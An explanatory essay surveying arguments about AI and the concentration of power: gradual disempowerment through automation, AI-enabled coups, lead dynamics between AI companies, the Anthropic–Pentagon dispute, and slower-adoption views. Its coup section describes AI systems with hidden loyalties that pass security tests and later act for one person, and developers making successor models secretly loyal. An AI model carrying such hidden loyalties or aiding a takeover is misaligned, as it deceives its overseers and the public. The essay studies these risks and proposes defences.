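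They expect automation to start at the bottom of large office-based companies. In their example, an AI system does a junior analyst's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most companies would cut staff gradually. They would hire fewer graduates, then none, and then use a bad quarter as a reason for layoffs. As the systems improved, the same would happen to middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives were left. Some boards might then replace the executives too.

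A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but that governments will have no incentive to fund the schools, because educated workers will no longer bring in revenue. Parents also vote, however, so this answer holds only if they have neither the money to pay for a school nor the political power to demand one.

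Another objection is that companies need customers, and people without wages can't buy anything. Drago and Laine reply that the owners will have their own plans, from protecting their position to colonising Mars, and that companies and states can trade land, energy and computing power with one another. Much of the economy could therefore continue without ordinary consumers. A single country also can't easily avoid this by taxing AI companies to fund a basic income for its citizens, because it might fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI.

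Drago and Laine describe this as what happens if nobody acts, and they think people can prevent it. Others find it less likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a discussion paper from Oxford's economics department, Carvalho (2025) calls AI that concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. Carvalho also considers it possible that AI will bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

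### Wealth fixed at the moment of automation

One chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, based on an earlier essay by Laine, deals with social mobility. Laine argues that money will matter more, not less as many people assume, once machines can produce almost everything, because it will be able to buy talent, which is hard to buy now.

Today a rich investor who wants to build a great company has to find gifted people. They are rare and hard to recognise, especially for someone without the same gift, and many care more about their own projects than about a high salary. This is why investors pay so much for a share in a small start-up. An AI researcher as good as the best human researcher would remove these difficulties. Anyone with enough money for the computers could run as many copies as they liked, and the copies would work on whatever the owner chose.

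People without money would then lose their main ways to rise in society. A founder has little to offer if an investment fund can launch hundreds of companies run by AI. Scientists and thinkers would face similar competition. Politics might change least, because voters probably want human politicians, and politicians make the rules about what machines may do. Drago and Laine don't expect governments to equalize people's starting positions. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic.

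In this argument's best case, society resembles Norway, but is richer, more unequal and unable to change. Everyone lives well on income from the machines, but a person's importance depends only on what they or their relatives did before automation, for example, whether an uncle worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI owners has almost unlimited power.

One historical example counts against the idea that the wealthy would keep their places. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Laine's argument suggests the reply that landowners could not simply buy the entrepreneurs' skills and ideas, whereas with HLMI the wealthy could. Even so, the example shows that the kind of capital someone owns matters. A family with its fortune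 in office buildings could do badly while shareholders in AI companies did well. The order among the rich might therefore keep changing, even if it became very hard for anyone else to join them.

Amodei compares the fortunes AI might create with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth at its peak equaled about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies and the firms around them together being worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. He heads one such company, so he stands to gain from the concentration he warns about in the essay.

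The public can keep control even when some people are extremely rich. The US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, in 1911 despite his fortune. The danger Amodei describes arises when such fortunes exist and the population has also lost its economic leverage. He sees an early sign of this in how AI investment ties the interests of large technology companies to those of the government. AI investment already accounts for a substantial part of US growth, and Amodei observes that the companies are reluctant to criticise the government, which in turn strongly opposes regulating AI.

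### Larger organisations run by fewer people

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nobel-winning economist Roger Myerson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions. He divides workers into two groups that the Covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because their jobs consist of receiving information, applying their knowledge to it and sending out the result. "Caretakers" had to go out because they look after things and people in a particular place.

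In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and other electrical inventions created demand for many more people who could process information. Large organisations therefore employed a big, educated middle class, which Myerson thinks may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the trend, because it can learn information-processing jobs from records of how experts respond to information. Caretakers would still have work, but companies and government departments would spend less on administration, and the world could end up with larger organisations directed by fewer people.

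Myerson also expects people to invest less in education if employers pay less for human intelligence. Firms have an extra reason to prefer machines because a trained employee can demand higher wages. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, and strengthening the local foundations of political institutions.

This version requires only AI that can do most of what people do remotely, not HLMI, so it could apply many years before robots can wire a house. Nurses, builders and refuse collectors could still strike, perhaps very effectively, so the population would keep a good deal of leverage. But fewer people would take part in important decisions and know how the organisations around them work, and those people are best placed to notice an abuse of power and object to it.

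### Owners in charge, or nobody

None of these versions of the argument depends on anyone intending harm. Kulveit and colleagues need only assume that managers, ministers and consumers follow their incentives, and Myerson that organisations cut costs. Drago and Laine assume somewhat more selfishness, since their powerful actors look after people only when they benefit from doing so. Amodei distinguishes the loss of economic leverage from cases in which a government subdues its citizens by force. Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this loss of power, because a minister who keeps human clerks out of principle still has to explain why the neighbouring country's administration is cheaper and faster.

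The versions differ more on who would be in control afterwards. Amodei expects a small group of very rich people to hold control, while Myerson expects the directors of large organisations to hold it. Drago and Laine expect human owners to be in charge "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues share Christiano's worry that nobody could supervise so much machine work, in which case owners might lose control along with everyone else.

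Competition can leave nobody in control even if the machines obey their owners. Suppose ten shipping companies have AI systems that follow every instruction. One owner would like to slow down and understand what the system is doing, but the other nine companies would then take that owner's customers. As a result, none of the owners chooses the overall outcome. A single company with no rivals could slow down without losing customers. Owners are therefore more likely to keep control if a few companies dominate than if many compete hard. More competition is the usual remedy for concentrated power, but here it could leave nobody in control.

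### Whether votes would be enough

Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations care about people partly because people vote, so a government may still have reason to care about them when it no longer needs their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats much of the problem as one for politics to solve, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

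Most pensioners produce little for the market and could not hurt anyone by striking, yet politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Adults would be in a similar position in a country where they all lived on an allowance that the state paid out of taxes on five AI companies. If a government halved the allowance, lost the next election and left office, people would have kept their political power without producing anything.

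Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and citizens would find it hard to follow or criticise the results. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people bypassed by the machines gradually lose the expertise to challenge the machines' decisions. They could then keep the vote and all formal authority while losing actual power. This argument is less persuasive if the machines do what their controllers intend. An elected government could tell its systems to explain a law in plain language or to write a simpler one, and the opposition could use different systems to check the answer.

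Voters would find competition harder to overcome. The five companies could threaten to move their data centres abroad, and a rival state that pays no allowance could spend the money on weapons. People would still choose their government, but it could afford fewer of the things they want. How much this matters depends on growth. An allowance equal to today's average income would take a tenth of national income if that income rises tenfold, but half if it only doubles.

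A greater danger is that a government loses an election and refuses to leave. Today it would need the cooperation of judges, officials, police and soldiers, and pensioners' votes count partly because such people would enforce the result. If machines replaced them, enforcement would depend on who controls the machines. But a government that ignores an election does so deliberately. In a democracy, therefore, it is hard to get from the four premises to a complete loss of power without either bad intent, which the main versions of the argument are meant not to need, or extremely harsh competition between states.

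*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, people who live on an allowance but can still remove their government depend on the machines but are not disempowered.

The argument is stronger for most of the world's people, who do not live in liberal democracies. Where elections do not decide who rules, people's leverage comes from their work, their taxes and the threat of revolt, all of which HLMI would weaken. Drago and Laine expect autocracies with HLMI to neglect their people, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse. Democracies would also become more fragile, because a government that wanted to ignore voters would no longer have to fear a general strike or a mutiny.

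## The case that a small group could take control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence even if nobody sets out to take it. But a few people might also use AI to seize power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies are the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

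Such a coup could come well before HLMI. The plotters would only need AI that beats the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. A coup could therefore happen while robots still can't wire a house and most people still have jobs.

In a middle case, a few people take control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, Hadshar describes a United States that still holds elections, which are won by the candidate who promises the nicest handouts. People go along with this because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

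### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. One is that a leader could have a workforce of machines that obey only that leader. A powerful head of state could press for systems that put the leader's commands first, whatever the law says. This is most dangerous in the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues expect generals to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but a race with another country could push them to deploy such weapons before proper safeguards exist. Systems in the civil service that obey the leader could be enough for a slower coup, in which a leader already in office uses surveillance, censorship and propaganda to remove the limits on their power one by one.

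AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law and their users while working for one person. A developer can copy a single compromised model into a whole workforce instead of recruiting people one at a time. If AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Military robots with hidden loyalties might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.

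Plotters could take control without loyal machines in the army if they alone had access to the strongest AI. They could use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to act. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, adds that someone with a large enough lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once and either disable them or turn them against the government.

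Solving alignment does not help prevent a small group from taking control. It removes one reason for plotters to hold back, which is the fear that their own AI might turn on them. In a post about their work, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that the danger closely resembles the more familiar one of AI seizing power for itself, except that the AI acts for a small group of people.

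### Why coups have needed people

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons under the plotters' control would have attacked the building.

80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. The outcome in such cases depends on whether anyone with weapons is willing to resist. A modest force of loyal drones could therefore be enough, even before machines had replaced the whole army, if it gave hesitant generals a reason to keep their troops in barracks.

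Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and few democracies slide all the way into dictatorship. This record is reassuring about the near future, but it comes entirely from a time when plotters needed a lot of human help, so it can't show how safe democracies would be if plotters could act without it.

After a takeover, loyal machines would help protect the new rulers from rivals as well as from strikes. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always depended on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might move against them. Company heads depend on boards and senior executives in the same way. A ruler who could replace these people with AI would have fewer rivals to fear, which is one reason such a regime might last.

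Machines built to refuse illegal orders could also be a better check than soldiers, who sometimes fire on crowds. Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised developer could not control everything. They also want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties. These measures have to be in place before the army deploys the machines, and whoever takes power later might be able to cancel them.

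### How a lead of a few months could grow

A company with AI far ahead of everyone else's would be in a strong position to seize power, but no company has such a lead now. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but argues that a lead of a few months could mean a very large lead in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

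If AI makes research ten times as fast, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by what would have taken two and a half years at the old pace, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The acceleration so far is much smaller. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which would make a three-month lead worth about six months of progress at the old pace.

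Such a lead would matter because people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them, and police may one day need drones to stop other drones. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, the police and the army would depend on that company for protection against its own product. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, Cotra compares the situation to a government staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

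One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra sees two problems with this: a tighter race leaves less time for safety work, and nobody knows how to arrange it precisely. The essay instead proposes two rules, with a third party to check that companies comply:

- Companies must let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

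The first rule would prevent exclusive access, but it would also let criminals buy the best hacking tools. For models too dangerous to release, 80,000 Hours suggests a compromise of sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. The second rule would do more against hidden loyalties than against a head of government who can change the law or gain enough power within it.

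### How likely it is

In November 2026 Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and colleagues' work, estimated these risks in its newsletter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), the version on the forum LessWrong, gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave both conditions together a 50% chance would put the risk from these routes at about 12%.

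More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- **An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.** Its rulers already face few checks at home, so they would need only to get ahead of other countries.
- **The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.** The politician has legal authority and an army, and the company has the AI and the people who know how to change it.

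Routes led by company heads alone add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

nonplus describes these numbers as a mixture of "gut estimates" and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. No coup of this kind has ever happened, so there is no record to check them against. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a similar probability, 25%, to the much milder outcome of rapid AI progress turning two large democracies authoritarian by 2040. The order of the routes is more useful than the 23% because it follows from reasons that other people can examine.

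Some of those reasons concern hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that the American company Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An autocracy would find it hard to overtake the democracies without access to these chips. But this concentration makes the second route more worrying, because one government has authority over most of these companies. For this reason, 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

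Controlling one country would also fall well short of controlling the future. Even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand their power from there. One way would be for that country's economy to outgrow the rest of the world's. A country with a quarter of the world's output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would have 99% of it after about 25 years. But it would have to keep its technology to itself for all that time, while every other country had a strong reason to copy or steal it.

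### Rival companies, governments and leaks

While the gap between the leading companies stays small, it is good protection against a takeover. Cotra's reply depends on AI research speeding up sharply, which may not happen. Even if it does, the followers could catch up if the speed-up soon ended. But some routes to control don't depend on a lead, since a president would still command an army that used only the second-best AI.

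Governments can also regulate a company, cut off its contracts or take it over, and 80,000 Hours expects powerful people to fight hard to keep their power, provided they can tell what is going on. Its profile includes an invented scenario in which they can't. A US president wants to block a merger between two AI companies, but the government's economic models, which run on one company's systems, forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked. Most people's personal AI advisers also favour the merger, and the president drops the plan. A government could guard against this by keeping AI advisers that run on different companies' models, though that only works if the rival models are good enough to detect the bias.

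Stronger government control over AI companies also makes it easier for officials to seize power. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by one. The executive branch might then decide which goals developers give the strongest models. Similarly, nonplus ranked routes through company heads as less likely because the government can stop companies, and thought most of the risk involved a head of government.

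The remaining objection is that conspiracies leak. Plotters have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might talk, and other large undertakings have needed even more people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak. An AI workforce could keep a secret much better. But the first secretly loyal model has to be trained, and as long as human engineers do the training and read the records, they have a chance to notice. The risk from hidden loyalties therefore grows as companies automate their own research. Legal protection for whistleblowers is most useful before that research is automated, while enough people inside could still report a plot.

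Leaks also matter less if the plan is not secret. A leader could openly replace officials with loyal AI systems and give efficiency as the reason.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over how the military could use the company's AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

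Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant risk to its supply chain, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

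Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

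Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". Nothing in these accounts suggests that either side was planning to seize power, but both showed what they could do. The government punished a leading AI company within a week of its refusal, which supports nonplus's reason for rating company-led routes as less likely. But the punishment was limited. Anthropic lost military business, and a similar loss would not stop a company that kept its best AI for itself.

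The department's position has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. Cotra's objection to companies with the power of states applies to a company that decides what an army may do. But a government could turn autonomous weapons and mass surveillance on its own voters. Training AI to obey the law would not have settled the matter, because the two sides disagreed about uses that the law allows. A company's refusal also protects the public only if its competitors refuse too, because a head of government looking for a partner would need just one leading company to agree.

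## The case that both effects will be slower and milder

Many researchers think it will take decades to put machines to use on everything they can do, a delay that gets little attention in the arguments so far. They expect AI to change work and medicine about as fast as electricity did, so they also expect elections, courts and regulators to have time to adjust. If they are right, neither a leap in progress nor a collapse of popular power is likely.

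### From invention to everyday use

The best-known version of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both of these from people's decisions to use the products. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this last step into early adoption and adaptation, with examples from software:

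| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same few ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A demonstration has to become reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn the tool, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Everyone has software made just for them | Organisations, and sometimes laws, have to change |

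Factories show how long adaptation can take. In the late nineteenth century, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when builders designed factories in which each machine had its own motor.

Medicine has its own delays. The British magazine Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospitals' attempts to use AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, and that these attempts often failed in real use. Some obstacles aren't technical. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are now obvious.

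Slow adoption gives institutions time to prepare, because AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it. Before a hospital relies on a diagnostic system, its doctors can test it, a regulator can demand a trial, and a legislature can decide who pays for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI, and people who do that work can still go on strike.

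This expectation doesn't fit HLMI, which by definition could do the supervising better and more cheaply too. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't look that far ahead. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they say they don't know what will follow the advanced AI their essay describes. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their case is therefore strongest for the coming decades and has little bearing on the long run.

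*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that superintelligent AI may be very different from earlier technologies. If so, slow adoption would delay the change without preventing it. If machines took over 2% of today's jobs each year, no single year would look like a revolution, but after fifty years none of those jobs would be left. A country would hold about a dozen elections in that time, and these would still matter because fifty years is much better than five for deciding how to share the machines' income. But people would have less leverage at each election than at the one before.

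Institutions cause part of the delay, so they may also fail to use the time it gives them. A government that can't modernise air traffic control in half a century may be just as slow to redesign its taxes for an economy without wages.

### What has changed since 2025

The claim that has held up worst is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it. Narayanan was more cautious in July 2026. His talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), presents the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he thinks people should take seriously. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress also counts against the 2025 claim. Narayanan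 still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is more convincing, because a machine can improve its own design without changing a hospital's procedures.

*Lab vs. Life* summarises another claim from the 2025 essay, that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This claim now looks weaker for software than for other work. The counterargument is that a machine that becomes very good at coding may pick up general skills, such as planning, and need little real-world feedback to advance in other areas.

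Recent AI agents give this some support. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen of them had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long and that simple operating systems are a common student project. But they accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Developers can train machines for such work without waiting for customers, because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs, while it can't check a nurse's work that way.

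The claim that people's use of AI lags behind what it can do has held up better. In a November talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, found the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after the first ones came out, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. A single product update can therefore remove some of the delay.

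How quickly hospitals, courts and building firms adopt systems that already work is a better test of the dispute than new capabilities alone. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, which concerns what happens after breakthroughs. Fisher and Severini (2025) likewise conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they have different beliefs about how technology changes history.

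Slow adoption protects us least against people who mean harm. In another essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They favour resilience, or spreading defences across society, for example by paying people who report software flaws. Defenders have coped before with tools that found such flaws far faster than people could. But resilience requires a government to pass laws, fund them and make its agencies cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this.

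Their concession also applies to coups. A president who wants a workforce of loyal machines would need only the army and a few ministries to adopt AI, not law firms and hospitals.

### Law and elections as forces of their own

In Silicon Valley, the fear of losing power has produced a meme about a "permanent underclass". Fernando Borretti summarises it in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* as the prediction that AI will automate all office work within a few years, after which nobody will be able to rise in society. Narayanan observes that many people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich before their skills lose their value.

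Ownership depends on politics, even if political power also follows from ownership, as the meme claims. A dentist in Ohio owns part of a data centre in Texas only because courts recognise her shares. The legislators who write company law can also tax the company or break it up, and a majority with no capital and no jobs could vote for legislators who would. On this view, law, elections and rights affect who holds power independently of who owns capital.

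Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that inefficiency has been an indirect form of protection (Krier, 2026). Leaders can't always get what they want, because the people under them are slow, misunderstand orders or have aims of their own. If AI carries out anyone's wishes easily and exactly, this protection disappears, and the "rules of the game" matter more than ever. Krier thinks the most useful work in the coming years will be using AI to improve liberal democracy, including the rule of law, the separation of powers and free speech. He is wary of populist remedies that would let everyone veto everything.

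*Liberalism Forever* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the far future. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. The paper warns that such plans sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, presumably because someone would have to restrain people who didn't want to wait. It recommends adapting existing liberal institutions to new problems.

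Kulveit and colleagues make the same observation about officials who stall, so the disagreement is about whether rules can work without such officials. Today's constitutions date from times when states needed soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, so nobody knows how well they would work if states no longer did. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, Borretti argues that a liberal democracy that no longer needed its voters would be fragile and survive mostly through inertia.

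Inertia can keep institutions in place for a long time, but it may preserve their formal roles better than their actual power. Most of Britain's hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999, long after the country had stopped depending on landowners, but the Lords had lost their veto over most laws in 1911. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to lose their actual power in a similar way.

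In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht takes a position between these views, expecting institutions to handle the immediate aftermath of full automation quite well and then to deteriorate irreversibly because people and the powerful no longer have leverage over each other. This seems the most plausible account for established democracies. A government elected the year after automation would face the same courts, the same opposition and mostly the same habits as the one before it. But if each election had a 1% chance of producing a government that ignored the next election and got away with it, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty elections would be about 40%. Leicht wants institutions to adapt faster to keep up with automation, which fits Krier's programme of reform but gives it a deadline.

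### Cheap expertise for ordinary people

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) suggests that AI could strengthen ordinary people. Experts, companies and politicians often have an advantage because they know more than the people they deal with, and AI could spread this knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. A patient could check whether an operation is necessary, a customer could find the bad clause in a contract, and a voter could compare a minister's speech with what the minister said last year. Page suggests that politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims.

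Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The gains were about as large as those from ordinary internet searches. This is encouraging but modest, since people have had search engines for decades and politicians still make dubious claims.

AI can also do monitoring that would take people too long. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Software like this can flag an odd restaurant bill, but someone with authority still has to make the politician pay the money back.

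Page's bad scenario is a version of the Stasi, East Germany's political police, that watches everyone. Near the end of the regime, it had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. Few states could afford that. AI would let a government assign an AI agent to every citizen to read their messages, look for early signs of disloyalty and send warnings or reports. China already has some of the necessary conditions, and Page cites a study finding that local unrest there increased government demand for facial recognition.

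The two scenarios use much the same technology but differ in whom it serves. Page says the good one requires AI to act for each individual user, and competition, transparency and market forces to limit the companies' influence over what it tells people. Even then, people who take every political question to an AI assistant run a risk, because they leave a record of their doubts. In Page's bad scenario, the state monitors these conversations.

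Critics reply that the powerful will have better AI. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper traces this dispute to 1984, when the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised "computer romantics" who expected each advance in computing to deliver its promised benefits for democracy. Winner thought computers mostly help people who already have power. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) describes AI as helping everyone pursue their existing aims, from a foreign intelligence service that spreads disinformation to a candidate who can't afford advertisements.

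How much a better model matters depends on the task. A citizen checking a minister's expense claim needs only a good enough model, because the minister's stronger one can't change what the receipt shows. In a lawsuit or a propaganda campaign, each side's success depends on how strong the other side's model is. But a tenant who could never afford a lawyer may still gain from a free legal assistant, even if the landlord has a better one. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, which favours Page's good scenario for now. That could change if companies kept their strongest systems to themselves or if AI research sped up sharply, as Cotra warns.

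More capable citizens don't automatically make a better democracy, either. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) examines how citizens can start referendums themselves. AI makes this easier by drafting laws and finding supporters, but the article warns that AI could also weaken public deliberation and civil society. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, complains that many people in AI would like a democracy without the politics. Voters who agree on every fact about a housing plan may still want different things, and fact-checking can't settle that disagreement.

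Information also does not give citizens the power to act on it. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser might prove that a minister had lied, but would still need a court, an election or a strike to do anything about it. HLMI would make strikes useless, so Page's good scenario would depend on the courts and elections that Krier wants to strengthen.

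## How far faster thinking can speed up medicine and other fields

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four for discovery and laboratory tests and six for trials in people. If AI did the first part instantly, patients would still wait six years, so development would be only about 1.67 times as fast. The trials are the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. OpenAI puts the average length of trials even higher, at nearly 7.5 years. If trials took 7.5 of the ten years, doing the earlier work instantly would make development only about 1.33 times as fast.

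This calculation covers the time one drug takes, not the number of drugs. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, ten times as many would come out six years later. Suppose the world now gets 50 new drugs a year, roughly the number that US regulators approve. A century's worth is then 5,000, and Amodei's prediction of a compressed century would require all of them within ten years. About 300 could come from trials already under way. The other 4,700 would have to enter trials in the first four years, which means about 1,175 successful drugs a year, more than 23 times as many as now. That is a very large increase, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

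Running more trials at once does not help when one discovery has to wait for the result of another. With six-year trials, a decade allows one full round and part of a second. How much medicine can speed up therefore depends heavily on whether Amodei is right that most discoveries don't rely on one another.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a more general version of the drug example. Let K be the amount of thinking that goes into research, E the amount of experimenting, and Y the output, with all three equal to 1 today. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, one can write

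Y = (½K^(−1) + ½E^(−1))^(−1)

This is a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If experiments stay at 1, more thinking has this effect:

| Thinking (K) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 |

Output can at most double, however large K becomes. Doubling the number of experiments would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4. The drug example uses the same formula with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 each.

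The ceiling comes from the exponent of −1. With the formula Y = K^½ · E^½, there is no ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise output tenfold, while a millionfold increase would raise it a thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a formula of this type when they allowed for laboratories, so much of the dispute about progress is about the value of the exponent.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives two reasons to think this number is close to −1. First, an earlier study he co-wrote estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one, though the study looked at how people's work combines with other people's, not with machines. Second, in his own field of economics, his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime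 by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

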